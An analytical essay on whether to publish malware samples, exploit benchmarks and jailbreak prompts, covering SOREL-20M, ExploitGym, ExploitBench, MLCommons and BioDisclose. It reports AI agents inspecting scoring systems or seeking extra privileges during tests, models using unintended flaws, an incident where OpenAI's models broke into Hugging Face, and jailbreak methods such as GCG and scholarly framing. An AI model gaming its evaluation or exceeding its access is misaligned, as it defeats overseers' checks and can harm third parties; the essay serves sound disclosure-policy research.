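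Sophos says that getting a file to run again would take knowledge, skill and time. But in the same post it says the header change is meant to prevent "accidental execution", which is a more modest and safer claim. The change is small and publicly documented, and the rest of the file is intact, so it was probably never much of an obstacle to someone who knew the Windows file format. It may have stopped novices in 2020, but a novice can now ask an AI model for help, and open-weight models can do much harder work, such as building a browser exploit from public fixes. This part of the defence is therefore weak for both old and new malware.

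The argument that attackers have easier sources is much stronger. SOREL-20M lists each file under the hash of the original, so anyone with access to a large live collection can search it for a working copy. Few attackers would repair a disarmed file if they could download a live one, so for common malware the release probably helped them very little.

*MOTIF* shows where this argument fails. Its creators work in the field but couldn't obtain many of the files they wanted. Some such reports from security companies cover malware used in targeted attacks, and nearly a third of the files the team obtained came from groups known for these attacks. If only one company holds a sample, publishing even a disarmed copy could make that company the easiest source. The argument also depends on other collections staying open, and the publishers of each collection can justify it by pointing to the others.

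SOREL-20M's files date from January 2017 to April 2019, so the newest was about 20 months old when the dataset came out in December 2020. Sophos expected the malware to try to contact control servers that no longer existed. This is plausible, but its post gives no figures. The dataset's labels include worms, file infectors and ransomware, some of which can do damage without instructions from a server. The malicious code in the calculator skill matched an older Python package except for the address, so an attacker may also be able to replace a dead address.

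The argument from age does not apply to a collection like MalwareBazaar, which asks for samples no more than 10 days old. The servers those samples contact may well still be running. Age also makes malware less useful for research. Chawla and Prasad trained a conventional detector on files from 2017 and report that its accuracy fell from 98.5% on files of that period to about 74% on files from 2025. However, the counts in their results table imply 87.8%, and they chose harmless 2025 files that behave somewhat like malware. A drop in accuracy is believable, but its size is uncertain.

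Sophos was probably right that antivirus products would recognise most of the files, and it published hashes so that vendors could add any they had missed. But a hash matches only an exact copy, and abuse.ch describes attackers making many versions of the same malware with different hashes, which is known as "hash busting". Antivirus products have other methods that may catch an altered version, depending on how much the attacker changes and how good those methods are.

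Antivirus products are least reliable at recognizing evasive malware, such as the EMBER2024 files that every product missed at first. Some products may still have missed these files in later scans, because a file needed only five detections to count as malicious.

Joyce and colleagues also tested their own detector on these files. The area under its precision-recall curve, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572. It fell partly because malicious files made up about 2% of the harder test and half of the ordinary one, which makes precision harder to maintain. But a second measure that does not depend on that proportion also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954.

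Sophos's argument that attackers have an easier source is the only part of its defence that can still apply to fresh or evasive malware, and only if a working copy is already public. A team that wants to use this argument should check that working copies of its own samples are public, which it can do by searching the open collections for their hashes.

Sophos also claims the security industry agrees that releasing attack tools responsibly makes everyone safer. The dispute over GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit, a few months after Sophos's post, is hard to reconcile with that claim. The company's examples, such as the Metasploit toolkit for testing whether attackers can break into a network, also differ from malware samples. A defender can use Metasploit to test a network, but would seldom have reason to run somebody else's ransomware on one.

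Some of the expected benefits are easier to confirm. Sophos hoped to encourage other researchers to create benchmarks. Joyce and colleagues adopted its disarming method for *MOTIF*, and *Binary-30K* reused its files five years later. It is harder to say whether any of this work improved antivirus products, since companies have much larger private collections and rarely explain what led to an improvement.

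### Is there any evidence of harm?

The papers and policies for these collections report no attacks traced to them. When abuse.ch restricted access to MalwareBazaar, it cited overloaded servers and did not mention misuse.

This is weak evidence that the collections are safe, because none of these papers looked for harm from them, and such harm would be hard to find. The same malicious file may be available from VirusShare, MalShare and a criminal forum. Every copy has the same hash, so an investigator who finds the file on a victim's computer can't tell where the attacker got it. If the attacker only learned a technique from the file, the investigator may find nothing that matches it. Download records could help, but VirusShare can't identify everyone who has copied its torrents, and people can download SOREL-20M without applying for access.

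The absence of reported harm is evidence against the most alarming prediction, that a public collection of millions of malicious files would lead to a wave of attacks obviously linked to it. But it can't rule out a modest increase in attacks by people who would otherwise have had to search a little longer for malware.

### What carries over to malicious instructions

SOREL-20M's method works because Windows reads a program's header before running it and will not run the program if certain values are wrong. Researchers can therefore break the header and leave the malicious code intact for study. A malicious instruction in an agent skill has no equivalent header. The agent acts on the same words a detector has to read, so removing them to make the skill safe also removes what the detector is supposed to find.

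A team could make a milder change, such as encoding the text or putting a warning in front of it, but anyone can decode the text or delete the warning, and a capable model may be able to read the encoded version directly. Scripts inside a skill are easier to disarm because a team can break the code. But while Windows doesn't repair a damaged header, an agent asked to install the skill might treat the broken code as an ordinary bug and fix it.

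Publishing only measurements would also be less useful for skills than it was for programs. EMBER's measurements were useful because detectors that relied on them worked well. Many skill detectors instead give the whole text to a language model, much as MalConv reads raw bytes, so they could not use a dataset of measurements.

Researchers can use a hash to obtain a sample only if someone has kept the file. VirusShare and VirusTotal have kept malware samples for many years, but skill registries delete malicious packages, and a later team may not be able to recover them as Guo and colleagues did. A hash-only release of skills therefore needs a lasting archive, and the archive's operator would have to decide who can download the originals.

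Precautions against accidents carry over much better. A coding agent that searches a folder of malicious skills may read one and follow it, even though nobody meant to run it. Keeping the skills in a password-protected archive prevents this, just as VirusShare's archives prevent people from opening malware by mistake. The password can be public as long as the agent has no reason to use it.

How researchers handle live malware is also a useful guide for tests that need an agent to read an attack. Chawla and Prasad kept their files in an encrypted store with restricted access, analysed them on virtual machines without a direct internet connection, and restored each machine to a clean state after use. They then converted the programs into readable code and had language models judge it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they also fine-tuned on Google's cloud service. That step is fairly safe for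 Windows malware, because the readable code does nothing unless someone turns it back into a program. But a model can act on a malicious instruction as written, so the isolation also has to cover the model and every tool and account it can use.

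## Can a benchmark test exploit writing without publishing exploits?

A team can test exploit writing without publishing exploits, because the model has to produce the exploit itself. The team can publish a vulnerable program and a way to recognise a successful attack. Malware researchers, by contrast, start with a harmful file and look for a safe way to share it.

Security competitions known as capture-the-flag can test exploit writing without publishing exploits. Organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, and a player who submits it has presumably broken in. *PACEbench* (2025) lists the 40-task Cybench among the benchmarks that use this format for AI agents. Because the flaws are synthetic, a published solution endangers no real software. But if a flag never changes, a model that saw it in training can submit it without solving the task.

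### Checking success without a stored exploit

ExploitGym applies the format to real software. Wang and colleagues drew 520 of its 898 tasks from 161 open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests for flaws, 185 from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it doesn't get the patch. The flag is new each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising an old one.

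Capturing a flag shows that the agent broke in, but not which flaw it used. Old software has many flaws, and agents often used a flaw other than the one in the task. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which only 157 counted as successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which only 120 counted.

The AI judges that decide this read the exploit files and the transcript of each successful run, which records what the agent wrote, ran and saw. Two of the researchers labelled 58 attacks by hand to test the judges. A judge using GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In the main results, people settled any disagreement between the two judges. Only the Claude judge assessed Anthropic's runs, which include those of Mythos Preview. In both of its errors on the hand-labelled attacks, the Claude judge accepted an attack that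 used the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

The team then switched the standard defences on and repeated the successful tasks.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
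| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Neither model retried the tasks it had failed with the defences off, so the lower totals may understate what the models could do.

Exploits are so hard to write that Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every task. They say this also helps limit contamination, since complete solutions are not widely available. That is less true of the Linux tasks, some of which come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include a working exploit and a write-up. The team reduced these exploits to simple triggers and removed exploitation details from the descriptions, but a model may have read the originals in training. The agents had no open internet access, and the judges were supposed to reject copies of public exploits, though they could miss copies they did not recognise.

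The lack of reference exploits also makes failures hard to interpret, because some flaws can crash a program but never let an attacker run code. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the ExploitGym team's estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with defences off. If so, Mythos Preview solved 25–29% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks. An agent may also be more likely to cheat when its task is impossible. This could have contributed to the July 2026 incident described in Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym test.

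A team could instead write an exploit for each task, keep it private and tell users only that the task is solvable. This would take a great deal of work for hundreds of flaws, but successful test runs also show that some tasks are solvable. Across all the ExploitGym experiments, including some six-hour runs, models solved 239 different tasks.

### What other benchmarks publish

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a fixed program instead of a judge to check exploits. It covers 41 patched flaws in V8, leaves V8's standard defences on and gives the agent the patch but no reference exploit. The program checks each of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. To check for a crash, it runs the same input on the vulnerable and patched versions. For the harder steps, the attack has to answer random challenges in three rounds, with memory arranged differently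 each time. In the main runs, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, and none received credit for it.

These checks produce the same result every time, but they depend on details of V8, so a benchmark for another program would need its own checks. ExploitGym's flag works for many kinds of software, but it needs an AI judge that can make mistakes. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main ExploitBench runs. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 ever reached it, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own agent software.

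Lee and Brumley released all the code and the packaged test environments. They say they want measurement to be transparent. They also say that the flaws already have patches and that, as far as they could tell, the models found no new ones.

Anthropic built SCONE-bench around smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A flaw in one can allow direct theft, so researchers can easily measure an agent's success by how much money it takes. The agent has to find the flaw and steal the funds in a simulation. The test needs no stored exploit, but the exploits are public anyway. According to the project's code page, safety-research's *SCONE-bench*, the 405 contracts come from DefiHackLabs, a collection of scripts that reproduce past attacks.

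A model may therefore have seen many of the answers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on 12 attacks that became public after every tested model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds. Using such recent attacks protects against contamination better than leaving out the scripts would, but 12 contracts is a small test, and the attacks will predate the training cutoffs of the next generation of models.

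Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, released the SCONE-bench dataset and the software that runs it with the same post. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* had earlier reported the company's reason, to help developers test and patch their contracts. Cheng and colleagues also argue that the public needs difficult benchmarks to judge what models can do. Epoch AI provides some support for this. It found that older cybersecurity tests, on which models already scored close to the maximum, could hide how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench showed the difference.

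Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests both attack and repair on 25 real systems whose owners pay people to report flaws. Its contributors write exploits, and its *Bug Bounty Setup Guide* is for people who have already reproduced the exploit for the flaw they want to add.

Exploits are harder to leave out of a test of repairs, because someone has to attack the repaired program to see whether the patch works. An input that crashes the program may be enough for some flaws, but many flaws in web applications never cause a crash. Heldt and colleagues also found that a patch that stops one exploit can fail against another, so a careful test may need several. A benchmark's developers could keep the exploits on a private scoring server, but outsiders would then have to trust the scores.

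| Benchmark | Tasks | Evidence of success | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898 patched flaws | A new flag and a judge's verdict | Not supplied; public for some Linux tasks |
| ExploitBench | 41 patched flaws in V8 | Random challenges | Not supplied; public for some flaws |
| SCONE-bench | 405 contracts that attackers exploited | Money taken in a simulation | Public in the source collection |
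| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 systems | Separate tests of attack and repair | Contributors reproduce one for each flaw |
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | A flag | Solutions apply only to the puzzles |

### Transcripts can contain the missing exploits

When an agent succeeds, its transcript usually contains the exploit and the reasoning behind it, so publishing the transcript makes a solution to the task public.

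Lee and Brumley say that all transcripts from public models are on Hugging Face. They do not mention releasing the transcripts from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, and give no reason for the difference. Mythos Preview accounts for only 246 of the 2,337 runs they report, but for nearly all of the complete exploits. The appendix that should explain what they share still contains the template's instructions.

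There is a good case for holding those transcripts back, because an attacker could not find some of the exploits in them by searching. Brumley's announcement for Bugcrowd, a security company, says that Mythos Preview exploited one flaw for which no public exploit exists, and wrote the first exploit for another that works on the most common type of desktop processor. For a third flaw, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, while the public ones were unreliable.

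A transcript from a public model seems less dangerous if anyone can repeat the run that produced it. GPT-5.5's one complete ExploitBench exploit came from a run that cost $17.80, but the model's developer may not let everyone repeat it. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tool. The transcript might therefore be worth much more than $17.80 to someone without special access. The filters may not stop everyone, however, since Lee and Brumley report using the general public interface.

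Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could finish an agent's partial exploits. They do not say whether they will release the ExploitGym transcripts, but their paper includes a condensed account of one successful attack by GPT-5.4. That attack failed once the team turned the standard defences back on.

Withholding transcripts makes the results harder to check. Bugcrowd's announcement says GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a flaw, for about half of the vulnerabilities, but the paper reports that it did so for only two of the 41 in the main runs. Readers can check which figure is right in the public GPT-5.5 transcripts. They can't check Mythos Preview's results this way, and accounts conflict over who tested it. Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted all the experiments, while Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models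 and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's team to verify.

One compromise would be to publish each transcript without the exploit code and let a few outside reviewers see the full version. Readers could still look for cheating. Lee and Brumley's review of the main runs found 19 serious cases of agents trying to inspect the scoring system or gain extra privileges, and a redacted transcript could show most of that behavior. But readers could not rerun the exploit or, for ExploitGym, repeat the judge's decision, which depends on the exploit files. OpenCyberRange keeps more of the material together in its PostExploitBench, but reviews each request for access and forbids training models on the tasks, transcripts or solutions.

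A team also needs to check each transcript for unpatched flaws before releasing it. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 without using the intended flaw. Many of the flaws they used instead were probably fixed long ago, since the programs were old versions. Running the exploits on current versions would help confirm this. Wang and colleagues promise to withhold anything previously unknown until a patch is available or 90 days have passed.

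Releasing transcripts only from public models will protect less as those models improve. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Transcripts from public models would then contain many more complete exploits, so a team should read each transcript before deciding what to release, whichever model produced it.

Other people can also publish solutions without asking the benchmark's creators. On Hugging Face, shirman claims that *ExploitGym Complete Answers* answers all 869 tasks in the current version of ExploitGym. This is hard to believe if 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and VulnCheck's reviewers found that much of what people post as exploit code is worthless. But anyone with a capable model can use the public test to produce and check real solutions, so a genuine collection could appear later.

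### Does the benchmark still help attackers practise?

Even without exploits or transcripts, these benchmarks give people a list of flaws, with a ready-made vulnerable program for each and often an input that triggers the flaw. The usual reply is that the flaws are patched and the information is already public.

The reply is mostly right about the information in ExploitGym. Most of the tasks based on open-source programs come from CyberGym, an earlier benchmark that already provided the triggering inputs. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version for a widely used testing tool, downloads the 236-gigabyte dataset automatically. But some flaws in the same projects had no public triggering input, because people had found them by reading the code or by other means. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write inputs for these flaws, then checked them by hand. They do not say how many of the 520 tasks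 use these inputs.

A new trigger can save an attacker some work, because even a model that has the patch may fail to trigger the flaw. In the main ExploitBench runs, the checks detected GPT-5.5 triggering 27 of the 41 flaws. A ready-made trigger might have helped with some of the other 14, although GPT-5.5 may have triggered some of those too, because the checks miss certain kinds of flaw.

Identifying which public triggers work saves attackers effort, just as it does with exploit code. For V8, Wang and colleagues started with 403 candidates and kept 185 that worked.

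As Kenna's figures showed, a patch does not protect every computer at once. V8 is also part of the Node.js server software and desktop applications such as Slack and Discord, which may receive a fix later than Chrome. Lee and Brumley also publish results for each flaw, showing which ones Mythos Preview could exploit. These results can help defenders decide what to patch first and attackers decide which flaws to work on.

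The best reason to think that these benchmarks give attackers limited help is that most of the difficulty remains after the flaw has been triggered. Even with a trigger for every task, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 45 tasks with defences on, or 5% of ExploitGym. Both benchmarks also run V8 without the rest of the browser. A real attacker would also need the exploit to work on a slightly different version, avoid security software and keep control of the machine afterwards, none of which Lee and Brumley test.

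The benchmarks are more useful as places to practise. An ExploitBench package contains several builds of the vulnerable program, a debugger and a scoring tool that an agent can use any number of times. The tool reports progress on each of the 16 steps, so a learner who fails to run code can still see how far the attempt got. Lee and Brumley recommend using the same feedback as a reward for training models. The package also saves users from having to build a realistic environment, as Ament and colleagues did for their Firefox tests.

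A free practice environment, like a collection of attacks, probably matters most to small groups, whether they attack or defend. It is a weaker reason for secrecy than a working exploit, because an attacker still has to turn practice into an attack. The newly written triggers are easier to hold back. A team could publish the tasks with public triggers straight away and release the tasks with new triggers only after most users have updated the software.

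## Why are jailbreaks and hazardous prompts harder to disclose than software flaws?

Disclosure rules for software assume that a flaw belongs to one product and that its developer can fix it. A team with a working exploit can therefore wait for the patch before publishing, but there is often no patch to wait for when the team has found a jailbreak.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

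An exploit usually works against particular versions of one program, but a jailbreak may work on models from several companies. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) presented hazardous biomedical requests as scholarly work. Models from all five companies tested gave technically detailed answers to some of these prompts, from 13% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 75% for Qwen 3.7 Max. The benchmark has no plain versions of the requests, so these figures don't show how much the scholarly framing raised the rates.

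Other jailbreaks transfer less well between models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG, an automated method that searches for text to attach to a request. The text it found for Vicuna, an open-weight model, succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna, 47% to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. Someone who finds a jailbreak therefore has to test many models to learn which companies to warn, and each company can fix only its own models.

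Developers also can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Many people are slow to install software patches, but they have a reason to install them eventually because they are the potential victims. With a jailbreak, the attacker chooses which model to run, and can keep an old copy for as long as it is useful.

A published jailbreak may still work on the next version of a model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Publishing the jailbreak was evidently not enough to get it fixed.

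It can also be unclear what a fix would be. The non-profit AI evaluator Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats only the most serious jailbreaks like software flaws. For these, which include "universal" jailbreaks that work for many kinds of request, Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days. For most other flaws, such as manipulation or hate speech, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, partly because some are unsolved research problems that no developer could fix in 60 days. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if the affected model has open weights.

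The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks similar to the one used for software flaws. Jailbreaks would be graded by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale could help companies decide which reports to handle first, but they would still need a way to fix the jailbreaks reported.

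Unlike a flaw report, a benchmark also compares systems. Even if it reveals no prompts, an attacker can use its scores to choose which model to try. A wrong score can also mislead customers about every model in the ranking.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 compares replies to plain requests with replies to jailbreak versions of the same requests, so differences in subject matter can't explain a change in the share of unsafe replies. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 24 plain requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. They built 12 attacks but left one out of the results because their automated judge could not assess it properly. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreak versions.

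The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), had an average gap of about 21 percentage points, which, given the overall average, implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. The results also varied by kind of harm, as these examples show.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies under attack | Change in percentage points |
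|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The largest increases were in areas where models almost always refused plain requests, so good behaviour on plain requests is a poor guide to behaviour under attack. The percentages do not describe requests in general, because the team chose requests that most models handled safely but at least two had answered unsafely.

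MLCommons divides its material as follows.

| Material | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and their average success rates | The specific attacks, prompts, templates and code |
| Scores | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; results for each kind of harm, averaged across models | Each model's results for each kind of harm or category of attack |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models, prompts and thresholds it uses |

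MLCommons keeps the complete records, including prompts, replies and human labels, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far it has described only one review, in which a member organisation reviewed the attack code.

Withholding the attacks keeps the results of the team's tuning from attackers, though not the techniques, which all came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. The team tried each attack's documented settings on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. It could not reproduce the success rates claimed for some of the attacks. Knowing which attacks work could save an attacker a good deal of trial and error, as with the public exploit code that VulnCheck reviews.

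### Judging a release by its worst realistic harm

Most people who download a set of jailbreaks will probably do nothing dangerous with them, so a decision based on typical use would nearly always favour release. Maple and colleagues instead asked what the worst realistic outcome would be, because they could not take the material back afterwards. They considered six factors for each kind of harm:

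- how severe the harm could be
- how many people it could affect
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

They assign no weights to these factors, so another team could use the same list and reach a different decision.

Indiscriminate weapons received special scrutiny because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and attackers need specialised knowledge. For this category, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful use. But child-safety experts said that scores for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these scores, which contain no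 abusive material, in future.

One condition for publishing these scores is including margins of error, which version 1.0 can't provide. With only 24 plain requests per category, a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time has an 8% chance of giving none in the test. The 1.56% for violent crimes comes from three unsafe replies out of 192 across all eight models.

The automated judge's errors add more uncertainty. On a set of replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the main results, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would have reported at least that share of all replies as unsafe, not 11.08% or 18.65%. Maple and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The labelled set may have contained fewer outright refusals, which are easy to judge.

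Other organisations publish the kind of detail that MLCommons withholds. FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to make four named models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each made to assist for under $300. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate chemical and biological results for 54 models.

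Naming the weak models helps customers avoid them and puts pressure on their developers. It also shows attackers where to start, though an attacker who can break a model for under $300 could cheaply find the weak ones anyway. All four models in FAR.AI's test run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can add safeguards in response. MLCommons has a better reason to be cautious about naming models because it tested only open-weight ones, and developers can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

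### The case for publishing attack prompts

JailbreakBench takes nearly the opposite position and publishes jailbreak prompts with the replies they produced. Chao and colleagues built it because many papers had withheld their prompts or used closed code, which made their results impossible to reproduce. Some community collections had also gone offline. Researchers who want to add an attack submit its prompts, which lets the organisers check for replies that the automated judge wrongly counted as harmful.

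Publishing the prompts makes surprising results easier to investigate. The GCG attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama 2, and its success rates were generally somewhat lower than earlier papers had reported. Chao and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Anyone can test that explanation by rerunning the published prompts. If the prompts were private, readers could not rule out a mistake in how the team ran the attack.

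Old prompts are less useful for testing new defences. A filter that blocks unusual-looking text reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. It had no effect on PAIR, an attack written in ordinary language, which still succeeded 69% of the time. Chao and colleagues warn that reusing prompts written for an undefended model shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve. To find out more, researchers need to adapt the attack to the defence, and for that they need the attack's code more than its old prompts.

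Chao and colleagues shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publication and gave three reasons for considering release safe. The first was that the code for most of the attacks was already public. This reasoning is good when an attack needs few queries. One attack needed about 25 queries per request on Llama 2, so publishing its prompts saves an attacker very little work. But GCG needed about 256,000 queries per request, and anyone who downloads its finished prompts avoids that work.

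Their second reason was that search engines could already find most of the information requested. That was plausible for 100 requests, including one for a phishing email, made to the models of 2024. It is less convincing if a newer model can combine scattered facts or correct a user's mistakes. The third reason was that developers could train their models to resist the published prompts, which would make the models safer but also affect their benchmark scores.

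SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Maple and colleagues report that its dataset is gated, so people must meet conditions for access before they can study the prompts. The dataset also has numbered versions, which let researchers tell which prompts a score refers to. Maple and colleagues still think the benchmark's creators should have weighed the release against the risks of misuse and of developers training models to do well on the test.

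Another compromise is to decide separately for each attack. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of weaknesses in AI models, updates its public dataset every week. Most records only describe the weakness and the affected model, but a small, reviewed subset also includes the prompts and the replies that confirmed the problem (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). Reviewing each record takes work, but it lets 0DIN publish some working prompts without releasing all of them.

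### When a test becomes training data

Chao and colleagues hope that developers will train on their prompts, while Maple and colleagues withhold theirs partly to prevent such training. Training on known jailbreaks may well make a model safer, but it contaminates any test that uses the same jailbreaks. A team that wants both a safer model and an uncontaminated test needs separate prompts for training and testing.

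Developers could also tune a model to satisfy an automated judge without making the model safer, so MLCommons withholds details of its judge. JailbreakBench publishes its judge but forbids submitted attacks and defences from using it.

Evidence on how long public benchmarks stay useful is limited. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study that found most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Several people worked on both BenchRisk and the MLCommons benchmark, so the study is not independent support. BenchRisk also assesses how well benchmarks guard against possible failures, so its finding means that most have little protection against becoming outdated. It did not measure how quickly their scores lose value.

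Publishing a jailbreak prompt gives developers a chance to train against it, but they don't always do so. In Chao and colleagues' tests, the most popular template on a site called Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, but on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. But the old DeepSeek jailbreak still worked on the next model.

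Public tests remain common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines four public tests with its own new adversarial test. If a model does worse on the new test, its developer may have trained it on the public ones, or the new test may just be harder.

Withholding the prompts only partly protects a benchmark. MLCommons took its plain requests from a public practice set, and developers can train against the published techniques it used. A developer that trained on the practice set would probably score better on the plain requests, which could make the resilience gap look larger than it is. MLCommons plans to use private requests in later versions.

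Testing a closed model also means sending the prompts to a company's computers. MLCommons began with open-weight models partly so that it could control who kept the data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but it tests closed models too, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Whether the items stay out of training data therefore depends partly on what those companies do with the prompts.

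Transluce may also give a developer only some examples of an attack and keep the rest private to check the fix. A model that refuses only the examples its developer has seen will fail this check.

Once a team retires a test, publishing its prompts no longer risks contaminating future scores. The risk of misuse may last much longer, because the prompts could still work on old copies of open-weight models.

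### When the answer itself is dangerous

In biology, the main danger may be the information a jailbreak elicits. If a model reveals a correct procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen, the procedure remains correct after every company has improved its safeguards. A biology benchmark can contain such information in its prompts, the models' replies and the grading notes.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 480 prompts for *BioDisclose*, based on 24 scenarios by experts. They graded replies from five models on a scale from refusal, through general concepts and technical detail, to a complete workflow. Claude Sonnet 5 gave technical detail or more in 9.2% of its replies, the lowest share, and Qwen 3.7 Max did so in 64.0%, the highest. Complete workflows made up less than 6% of each model's replies. The team did not test whether any of the instructions would work, so these figures don't measure how much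 the replies would help an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues' release policy separates what readers need to understand the study from what they would need to repeat it. They plan to publish sanitised scenarios, redacted templates, the grading scale, their code and the overall results. They will keep the full high-risk prompts, operational details and the most serious replies out of public repositories. Researchers may apply for access to this material, but they can get only the part their project requires.

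The policy also treats replies differently according to their grade. Zhu and colleagues will generally share refusals and general discussions after a routine check, may redact technical details from more detailed replies, and will not publicly release complete workflows. The published percentages imply that, of 2,400 replies, about 57 (2%) are complete workflows that would be withheld and about 809 (34%) are other detailed replies that could be redacted.

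The grading notes need as much care as the replies. For each scenario, Zhu and colleagues listed five details that would make an answer more useful to someone attempting the task. A list of the correct details would give away part of the answer. The policy restricts operational details but allows the release of "critical-detail metadata". Releasing this metadata should be safe if it records only whether a reply contained each detail, but not if it includes the details themselves.

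Redaction also limits what outsiders can test. They can check the statistics, but they can't test whether a model will reveal a dangerous procedure when the pathogen's name in the prompt has been replaced with a placeholder.

WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, avoids some of this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed sensitive material before publishing the questions. A model's reply can be a single letter, so publishing the replies reveals very little. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, such a test doesn't measure how much a model would disclose in its own words. Because the questions are public, a developer could also train a model to get them wrong while leaving much of the underlying knowledge intact.

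### Can outsiders check a test they cannot see?

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, objected that outsiders could not verify the safety tests that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research ran on models before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. The same objection applies to a benchmark with private prompts, since readers must trust that its creators wrote and graded the prompts properly.

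MLCommons has published enough for others to partly check its results. Another team could take requests from the public practice set, apply published jailbreaks and test the same eight models using the same scoring rules. Similar results would make the original ones more believable, but if the results differed, nobody outside MLCommons could tell whether the cause was a mistake or a different choice of attacks.

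Maple and colleagues discovered after testing that one of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate the prompts for one attack. They had also used it to choose the attack settings, so its resilience gap may be overstated. They disclosed the problem, but outsiders could not have found it from the published scores. Readers can see that the judge's error rates conflict with the main results, but they would need the graded replies to find out why.

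Controlled access can solve this if the reviewers are independent. A member organisation is a weak choice because it has a stake in the benchmark's reputation. Researchers with no such stake would be more convincing, provided they could rerun the tests and publish any disagreement. MLCommons could also publish a hash of the full prompt set now. The hash would not reveal the prompts, but reviewers could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed them.

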